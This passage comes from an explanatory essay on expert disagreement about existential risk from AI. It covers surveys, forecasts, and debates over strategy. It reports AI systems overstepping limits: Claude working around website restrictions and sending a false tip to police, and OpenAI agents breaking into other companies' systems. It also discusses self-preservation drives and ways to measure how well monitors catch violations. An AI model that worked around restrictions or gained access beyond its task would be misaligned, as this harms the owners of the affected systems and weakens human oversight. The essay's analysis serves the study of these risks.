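| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole, because the middle forecaster can be a different person for each period. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3023, so the figures are better evidence of attitudes than of risk. They do show that the sceptics weren't complacent about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

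Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic thought it would take until 2450. Sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to remain difficult and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop AI this capable and then not deploy it widely.

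The two groups disagreed most about what AI would do of its own accord. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%.

### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found a similar division between two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. People with the first view also want AGI sooner than those with the second. Field defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific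 and technical research than the best human scientists.

The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
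| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups nearly agree that AI will develop drives for self-preservation. They differ far more about whether people could simply switch off a badly behaved system. If the averages are right, they disagree more about whether people can control AI than about whether it will have such drives.

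But the sample is small. Field emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the survey. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

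Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but an error in the abstract makes that look more likely than it is. The abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system reason to preserve itself and gain resources. That figure is actually the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. In Field's table, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it, so more than 37% must have heard of it.

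People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of cause is unclear, because reading about safety may make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it, and someone who takes a job in the field will both read about safety and worry.

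Field gave each participant one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about powerful technology and the other an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their minds either. Lack of familiarity may explain why some AI researchers have no firm view, but it doesn't explain why well-informed sceptics remain sceptical.

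### What podcast guests disagree about

Both of these studies relied on people willing to answer questions, whereas *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong 2026, revised in September) used what people had already said in public. It analysed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026 and featured many prominent people in AI. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including some the guest had left unstated. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

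Koçak and colleagues then used the models to compare every pessimistic argument with every optimistic one from a different speaker and look for the premises on which they clashed. They call a clash a root disagreement if it would remain after the two speakers had settled all their other clashes. They sorted the root disagreements by type and compared the mix of types with the mix among the premises in the arguments.

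| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts, although such claims made up less than two-fifths of the premises. Few of the root disagreements were about definitions. Speakers often talked about present facts but seldom disagreed about them. Values mattered more in a separate debate about AI companions, where people argued over what counts as a real relationship.

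One comparison is between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and he thinks a personal AI assistant will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He adds that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that an existential mistake allows no second chance. The models traced their dispute to three questions: whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of good AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure, and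 whether the history of countermeasures applies to an irreversible failure.

The method has limits. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this shows only that the models usually understood what a guest said. Deciding which disagreement underlies the others takes more judgement. The guests also came from a single podcast that leans towards science and technology, so they are not a fair sample of experts, and they may not have given their real reasons.

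The list of categories also has no place for disagreement about what counts as good evidence, which Rosenberg and colleagues found to be one of the deepest disagreements. If one person trusts theoretical arguments and another doesn't, they might disagree for that reason alone about whether a superintelligence would seek power, and the models would record a dispute about causes. Still, the finding that values play a small part fits the adversarial collaboration, where nobody was indifferent to extinction. It also means that evidence could in principle narrow the dispute, and by late 2026 there was a good deal more evidence on three of the points that divide the two sides.

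### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

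The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

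Experts made the same kind of error about harder mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median of 339 experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. The panel put the chance by 2030 at only 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. On 20 November 2026, about a year after the panel's report, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, that he had found with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) records that the community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it the next day.

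A single early success doesn't prove that the panel was badly wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But it is one more result that came sooner than expected. A small group of forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had also expected a longer wait, though their question required the AI to work independently. Their median date in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude for part of the proof, so it may not count for that question.

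Concerned experts can reasonably say that the people least worried about AI have also been the most surprised by it. Sceptics can reply that their low estimates of risk never depended on AI being bad at mathematics. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely AI was to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, and neither group thought it would change the risk of catastrophe much. The median sceptic's estimate of that risk would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if it happened.

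So the proof is strong evidence about how fast AI is improving, but only weak evidence about whether it will cause extinction. Most sceptics had already accepted that AI would overtake people at nearly all mental work this century. They doubted that it would then quickly gain power over the physical world. Still, faster progress on software tasks makes their date of 2450 harder to defend, since AI that can do research might also speed up work on robots.

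Two questions from the adversarial collaboration would test this more directly. One is whether an AI-controlled robot can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions by 2030. Sceptics gave this a 5% chance and concerned participants 20%. The other is whether the computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI will fall a hundredfold within a month. Both sides would take such a fall as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. Sceptics gave it a 2% chance and would triple their estimate of catastrophe if it happened. Several years without such a fall would be evidence for gradual progress, even if the total progress was large.

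### Whether AI systems act against instructions

Almost everyone in the 2023 study argued about misbehaving AI in the abstract, but by 2026 there were real cases. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that, during its own tests and everyday internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

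Anthropic's account is consistent with seeing AI as an agent or as a tool. Someone who sees AI as an agent would say that Claude did on a small scale what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, because it had a task and treated a rule that stood in the way as an obstacle. Someone who sees AI as a tool can point out that Claude was trying to finish work that people had given it. An employee who ignores a sign to get a job done is breaking a rule, but that doesn't suggest a plan to take over the company.

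An AI system working around a website's restrictions weakens the claim that such systems are tools that only do as they are told. It is also a demonstration, which the sceptics had said would move them more than theory. How far it should move them is less clear. METR's question is whether a system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and working around a website's restrictions shows none of these abilities. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents earlier in the year came closer, because those agents were trying to acquire resources.

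The conditions of another question in the 2023 study have been partly met. The question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. Hacking that a system undertakes by itself counts as such behaviour, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this in 2026. But the developer must also respond by shutting the system down for good or trying to, and companies have mostly responded with tighter restrictions.

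Researchers could distinguish between the two interpretations by changing the task. If Claude works around restrictions only when they block something it has been told to do, the cause is probably overeagerness to complete the task, which better training may fix. If it keeps gathering access or avoiding oversight when this doesn't help with the task, it probably has aims of its own. The test would have to use situations the model can't tell from ordinary work, because Claude often suspects it is being evaluated. A clear result would matter to both sides, because their estimates differed most on the probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction.

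### Whether people catch failures in time

Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected dangers to become obvious before they became critical. Concerned participants thought companies would move too fast, and that the most dangerous failure might leave no time to respond. The incidents of 2026 offer some support for both views, because Anthropic found and published the problems, but often late.

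In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done no harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). A two-month delay is tolerable for a stray message, but at the rate of progress METR reports, it is more than half the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double.

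The same discovery can show both that training failed and that oversight worked, and participants in the 2023 study already disagreed about which matters more. Most would have been more worried if METR had found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Some of the concerned group would have been less worried, because the finding would mean that evaluators were good enough to notice and that people had time to act. One of them couldn't decide, because the finding would make a proper response from governments more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer.

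LeCun's argument about countermeasures has held up fairly well so far. Nobody has reported an incident of this kind that people could not recover from, and developers have changed their practices after each discovery. But this doesn't refute Yampolskiy's claim, which is about irreversible failures. A long record of recoverable accidents is reassuring only if the next accident is similar to the earlier ones, and a system able to hide its behaviour would produce a less alarming record than one that couldn't.

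A company that counts only the failures it has found can't tell how many it has missed, but it could estimate the number by planting some on purpose. Suppose it hides 100 violations among its agents' records and its monitors catch 80. If the monitors also catch 40 real violations, the true number is probably around 50, provided the real ones are as easy to spot as the planted ones. Repeating the test with each new model, and recording how long detection takes, would show whether oversight is keeping up with the models. If monitors catch a larger share of violations, and catch them sooner, as models become more capable, the sceptics' confidence will have much better support, but if monitoring gets worse, as the UK's AI Security Institute fears, concerned experts will have a stronger case even without a disaster. The hardest part is making the planted violations match the real ones, because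 people have to invent them, and a system cleverer than its testers might fail in ways they hadn't thought of.

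## Why people who agree the danger is high differ on what to do

People who agree about the danger can still make opposite choices. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He kept his job, while Coxon left the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, both men faced the same dilemma, because any company that stops alone gives the lead to whoever worries least.

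### The same risk, opposite strategies

The right strategy depends on what each option would achieve as well as on the size of the risk. In a hypothetical example, Ada and Tom both put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25%, and both think a worldwide halt would cut it to 5%. But they disagree about how well safeguards work and how likely a campaign is to bring about a halt.

| | Ada | Tom |
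|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that safeguards remove | One tenth | Two fifths |
| Gain from safeguards | 2.5 points | 10 points |
| Chance that a campaign achieves a halt | 20% | 3% |
| Expected gain from the campaign | 0.20 × 20 = 4 points | 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points |
| The same, if a failed campaign adds one point of risk | 4 − 0.80 = 3.2 points | 0.6 − 0.97 = about −0.4 points |

Ada should campaign and Tom should build safeguards, although both would give the same p(doom) in a survey. In the last row, a failed campaign leaves the world slightly worse off, perhaps because it produces a badly designed law. Ada would still campaign, but Tom now expects the campaign to do harm, so he has a reason to oppose it rather than just stay out of it.

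Tom's opposition depends on a small difference in his estimate of the campaign's chance of success. If that chance is p, the campaign does more good than harm when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). If Tom raised his estimate from 3% to 5%, he would welcome Ada's campaign, though he would need an estimate above 52% to prefer her plan to his own. Nobody can forecast politics to within two percentage points. People with almost the same beliefs can therefore see each other's work as either useful or harmful.

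### What the quoted estimates refer to

Ada and Tom mean the same thing by 25%, but Dario Amodei's 25% is less specific. When an interviewer at a conference asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term p(doom), and he put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75%. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a society-ending disaster, but Amodei's phrase doesn't specify either.

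Other widely quoted figures also refer to different outcomes. Fortune (2023) quoted an earlier estimate by Amodei. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) gave a range so wide that it mainly rules out a low risk. His 2025 figure is from the summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
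| Amodei | July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | "This will go wrong" |
| Karnofsky | October 2023 | 10% to 90% | Misaligned AI runs the world, or something similar, if developers build advanced AI soon and much as they do now |
| Karnofsky | July 2025 | About 50% | Things do not go well, if humanity remains reckless |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

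The outcome people fear affects which policies they favor. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research believes that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%. Scott Alexander thinks Amodei sees a fairly high risk of something like a permanent dictatorship. If both are right, much of Amodei's 25% is the risk that people will use AI to seize power, and it makes sense that he works so hard to keep advanced chips away from authoritarian governments. Someone whose 25% was entirely the risk of AI takeover would expect much less benefit from that policy, because a misaligned system built in a democracy would be just as dangerous.

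### The exchange of April 2026

Alexander and Shlegeris made these remarks in an argument that began on X in April 2026. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI but was writing in a personal capacity, had said that effective altruism's effect on AI risk was only about 55% likely to be positive. When someone asked what the movement had done wrong, he answered that "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" avoided talking about dangers that had not yet appeared, and played down their own concerns so they wouldn't look alarmist. He also thought they had the burden of proof backwards, because they assumed that alignment was under control until someone proved otherwise, but that governments couldn't cooperate until someone proved they could.

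Alexander replied that this was untrue. He quoted Karnofsky calling the situation "terrifying" and saying a world that shared his views would probably pause. Amodei had given his 25% and said he wished there were five to ten more years before AGI. Alexander argued that neither man had called every plan except a pause hopeless, because neither believed it.

His larger complaint was about tactics. He thinks every available plan will probably fail, so he wants people to pursue many at once, and he accused MIRI and some people in PauseAI of sabotaging other plans to force everyone into their own. Without safety-minded people in the industry, he thought, the race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with nobody doing serious alignment work. A campaign for a halt might have gained a couple of years, but he saw little value in a delay unless the world used it to recognize the danger.

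Bensinger asked how a critical post could damage Anthropic's plans. He doubted that an interpretability researcher would become depressed and stop working because someone at MIRI had criticised the company. He also pointed out that Amodei's January essay begins by attacking views like MIRI's, and he saw no reason to count that as cooperation if his own criticism counted as sabotage.

Shlegeris, the third commentator, thought both Bensinger and Alexander had misdescribed the people involved. He said Bensinger had grouped Anthropic's leaders with former Open Philanthropy researchers, such as Karnofsky and Carlsmith, who had been analysing the dangers of superintelligence for years. He thought the complaint about the burden of proof was somewhat fair to Anthropic but not to the researchers, and he called Amodei's low estimate of takeover risk indefensible. He also argued, against Alexander,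 that people at MIRI criticise other plans because they sincerely think those plans are bad, and that they spend very little effort on this criticism.

Bensinger apologised for making his criticism sound broader than he intended, and Alexander withdrew the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining others. They still disagreed, mostly about Anthropic. Bensinger considers its conduct absurdly irresponsible, whereas Alexander regards Amodei as something between a friend and an ally of convenience, and thinks needless hostility could turn him into an enemy.

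The portfolio argument holds only if the plans don't damage one another, an issue also covered in the last row of Ada and Tom's table. Whether the plans do damage one another depends on several factual questions.

### Whether governments could enforce a halt

Bensinger wrote that governments are "incredibly trigger-happy" about banning things and have banned technologies far less dangerous than superintelligence. Alexander called this too glib, because he doubted that any government had ever competently banned something as valuable and as far along as AI. Bensinger agreed that this history doesn't make a halt easy, but he thought it should move people from believing a halt is impossible to believing it is "hard but maybe doable".

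Past bans support that modest claim. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but manufacturers had substitutes to sell. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme despite having signed it. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop North Korea, which left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

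A halt on superintelligence would need better compliance than treaties on nuclear and biological weapons have had. The world survived when another country acquired nuclear weapons, but MIRI thinks a single successful violation of a halt could kill everyone. In one respect, a halt would be easier to enforce than a ban on biological weapons, because a dangerous training run needs huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, while a biological weapon can be made in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

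A US order of June 2026 is newer evidence of what one government can do. Days after Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the order barred foreigners from using them, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models because it could not easily sort users by nationality, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). A person familiar with the decision told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

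So a determined government can stop an American company within days. But the order restricted the use of two finished models, not the training of new ones, and the government lifted it within weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials were worried about cyberattacks and unauthorised Chinese access. A government that acts for these national security reasons might be just as willing to build the same model in secret. The episode also offers no evidence that China would accept a common limit.

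Companies' attitudes have also shifted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was forced to pause its own model training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July. The programmer Simon Willison lists Amodei among the signatories of that month's letter from AI company employees. Six months earlier, Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable in his essay. The two positions are consistent, because the letter's signatories are asking for the means to slow down later. But anyone who wants those means must think there is some chance governments could use them.

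Karnofsky gives the most detailed account of how a campaign for a halt could backfire. Governments might limit large training runs but let companies keep stockpiling chips and improving their algorithms. When the limit ended, progress could then be much faster than if there had been no pause. A weakly enforced rule might also keep cautious developers out of AI while careless ones carried on. He thought a pause would be bad if it came by executive order, was patchily enforced and had a good chance of being cancelled by the next president. But he thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even without international enforcement at first, because other countries would see how seriously America took the threat. He had little confidence in either guess.

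Commenters on his essay disagreed about what the public would accept. Ryan Greenblatt thought that a pause that covered hardware and lasted more than ten years would more or less dismantle companies like Nvidia, and that voters would not support the job losses. Geoffrey Miller thought campaigners could succeed without a perfect law, because ordinary people might come to despise AI research so much that investors and recruits stayed away.

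### Who has to prove what

In most engineering, the builder has to show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe. Bensinger argues that AI companies should meet the same standard. Many people in the industry accept the principle. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that, if everyone thought as he did, developers would have to make a very strong case for safety before going further. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, found that 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe.

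The disagreement is about how to act while no such rule exists. An aircraft manufacturer bears the burden of proof because a regulator can ground its planes. If one AI company holds itself to that standard and its rivals don't, it stops while they continue. Karnofsky therefore supports the rule as a law but doesn't think Anthropic should follow it alone. Halt advocates can answer that a company that uses this excuse should at least campaign hard for the law.

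Bensinger is right that people should not demand proof from one side and give the other the benefit of the doubt. But holding both sides to the same standard would not necessarily favour a halt. Someone as pessimistic about politics as Tom and as pessimistic about safeguards as Ada would expect safeguards to gain 2.5 points and the campaign to lose about 0.4. Someone with the more hopeful view of both would expect 10 points from safeguards and 3.2 from the campaign. With these invented numbers, campaigning is the better choice only for someone who, like Ada, is pessimistic about safeguards and more hopeful about politics. Other numbers would give other answers. If safeguards remove almost none of the risk, for example, even an unlikely halt becomes the better bet. MIRI therefore has to argue mainly about alignment and can't rely on the history of bans instead.

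### Whether blunt warnings cost credibility

Bensinger judges Anthropic's leaders by whether their average public statement, weighted by how prominently they display it, would tell a newcomer how dangerous the situation is. He doesn't deny that they have said frightening things. But by his standard, Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" counts for little, because Amodei gave the figure only when an interviewer asked and, Bensinger remarks, "nobody outside the x-risk ecosystem" knows what the phrase means. Bensinger also objects that Amodei, while expecting extremely powerful AI within a few years, told lawmakers that long-term risks were abstract and distant, and best approached through more immediate ones.

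The January essay, however, suggests that Amodei was not trying to bury his message about the danger. He gave it to reporters before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage. But Greenblatt, whom Bensinger quotes, thought people who skimmed the essay might not realise how severe the outcomes could be, and that it wrongly implied Anthropic had alignment covered.

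Alexander believes that blunt warnings can also drive listeners away. Readers have told him that MIRI put them off at first and that they took AI risk seriously only after reading his calmer version. He suspects that Amodei sometimes sounds inconsistent because he wants to warn people without being mistaken for someone from MIRI. Shlegeris doubts this, since most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI and finds an AI catastrophe implausible.

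Karnofsky thinks candour has little effect. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he constantly described the situation as terrifying and that nobody seemed to react. He predicted that if everyone in the industry suddenly said what they thought, "it would change almost nothing". He thinks political will is more likely to come from new evidence, such as a serious incident. He also thinks asking for too much can backfire. He believes that if Anthropic had backed a licensing system when the idea was briefly fashionable, it would have lost a great deal of credibility and no such system would have followed.

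Coxon's resignation tested part of this. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, added that its more senior employees tended to be more worried, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. People outside the industry noticed, but many did not take the warnings at face value. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated it as a threat.

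What a speaker stands to gain probably matters. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, so he had no reason to inflate its value. He still had shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to make him richer. Hubinger and Marks can't make the same claim about Anthropic while they work there, however sincere they are.

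Karnofsky's prediction has held up only in part. He had said he would have "egg on my face" if everyone secretly wanted to slow down, and he named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and people working on AI in China as unlikely to want that. Senior people at several leading companies signed the July letter, which suggests that the wish was more common than he thought, but the letter is not evidence about the people he named. It also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, so it may have resulted more from a dangerous incident than from candour, as he had expected.

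Polling suggests that many voters who believe AI is dangerous don't treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken three months before Coxon's post, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A campaign that persuades more people of the danger might therefore change few votes unless it also makes the danger feel urgent.

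The public's support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligence, with 25% against. The results came out the day after Coxon's post, so they don't measure its effect. But when the AI Policy Institute, in *The AI Safety Majority*, asked voters in June to choose between mandatory standards and an outright ban, they preferred standards by 66% to 21%. Similarly, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre if it would otherwise be built without any AI-specific rules, but only 38% did if it came with safeguards. So Yudkowsky has some reason to think blunt demands are popular, though many voters who support a halt may do so only because they aren't offered another form of protection.

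### Whether safety staff slow or speed the companies they join

Some advocates of a halt think a person who fears AI should not help to build it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, called Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic. She told the podcaster Liron Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Mikhail Samin makes a narrower objection on LessWrong. He thinks some people at Anthropic do very useful safety research, but that dozens of others make its models more capable because they believe the company should be at the frontier. He says these people would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic's reputation for safety therefore leads people who are worried about AI to speed up its development.

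There is a historical case for this. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wanted a model capable enough for people to discuss human values with it, and he pushed to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once when some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. The group published its findings, and GPT-3 encouraged researchers at rival companies to ask for bigger budgets.

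Karnofsky thinks others were not far behind. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his fears left the industry now, progress would slow only slightly, and competitors would be delighted and hire more easily. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks losing the safety work would do more harm than the slowdown would do good. He concedes that a mass departure ten years ago would have gained more time, though he doubts anyone would have used it well. His wife's stake in Anthropic gives him a large financial interest in this argument, and he advises people to judge his reasons for themselves rather than trust him.

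One of those reasons counts partly against Karnofsky. He has noticed that when safety researchers leave a company, the company moves people from improving its models to safety work. If so, a researcher who joins a safety team may free someone else to make the models more powerful. Karnofsky mentions this as a drawback of working for careless companies, but it could apply to careful ones too. The newcomer helps only if they do better safety work than the person they replace, by enough to make up for any resulting speedup in model development.

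He suggests that eight or nine out of every ten talented people who care about safety should go to the most responsible company they can find, and one or two to the others. Shlegeris has argued that even ten such people inside a reckless company could make a large difference by pressing for cheap precautions. The power of the post also matters, since a board member can vote to delay a model and a junior researcher cannot. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned, while warning that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment.

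Coxon's own evidence is mixed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected pressure to race would eventually make it do so. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and made it easier to justify pushing ahead. Neither his four months at the company nor Karnofsky's guesses can settle whether people like them speed up AI on balance. It would help to know how often safety staff have delayed or changed a release, and whether rivals then gained ground, but companies seldom publish such decisions.

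### Whether early warnings helped start the race

Alexander argued that anyone at MIRI who accuses others of speeding up AI should first admit MIRI's own part in it. He said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first major investor, and that MIRI's talk of superintelligence excited Silicon Valley. MIRI did add that the technology would destroy the world, but if Alexander is right, this blunt warning backfired because investors heard only that the technology would be immensely powerful and make someone very rich.

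Bensinger calls this a myth. He doubts that MIRI brought advanced AI closer overall, and he says fear of doing so has restricted everything he has written in thirteen years there. Shlegeris, who often disagrees with MIRI, also found the accusation unfair.

Yudkowsky made that introduction, but DeepMind might have found another investor. The case is stronger for OpenAI, whose founders were partly reacting to their fear of DeepMind. The journalist Karen Hao argues that no other company was willing to spend unlimited sums on scaling until ChatGPT had shown that the spending was worthwhile. If she is right, the fears that led to OpenAI may have brought the race forward by years. Even then, only some of those fears came from MIRI, and Musk and Altman decided for themselves how to respond.

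The early warnings also reached a different audience, the investors and engineers who could build the technology. Today's campaigns are aimed at voters and politicians, and because the race began long ago, there is less racing left for them to provoke. The remaining danger is that a government will hear what Alexander says the investors heard and decide to build the technology before anyone else does.

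## How the division shapes research and funding

People who think only a halt can prevent extinction have little reason to spend their careers on alignment, and people who worry mainly about the harm AI does now have little reason to study superintelligence. MIRI is the clearest example of how beliefs about risk shape research, because it has changed its work several times as its leaders changed their minds.

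### MIRI's change of work

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, a mathematical approach to how an ideal reasoning system would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a more engineering-focused programme, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed". A bigger change came early in 2024, when MIRI's new chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

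Bourgon gave two reasons for MIRI's move to policy work. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also found politicians and the public more willing to listen. Yudkowsky's 2023 article was *Time*'s most popular page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he considered it more likely to succeed than any other plan.

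MIRI's decision makes sense if its estimates are right, since an unlikely plan can be the best one available. But the evidence for those estimates was thin. A popular article and an attentive meeting don't show that governments would stop a profitable industry, and the failure of MIRI's own programme is only weak evidence about everyone else's. One colleague dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength and that regulators' scientific advisers and AI companies needed better technical evidence of the danger. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

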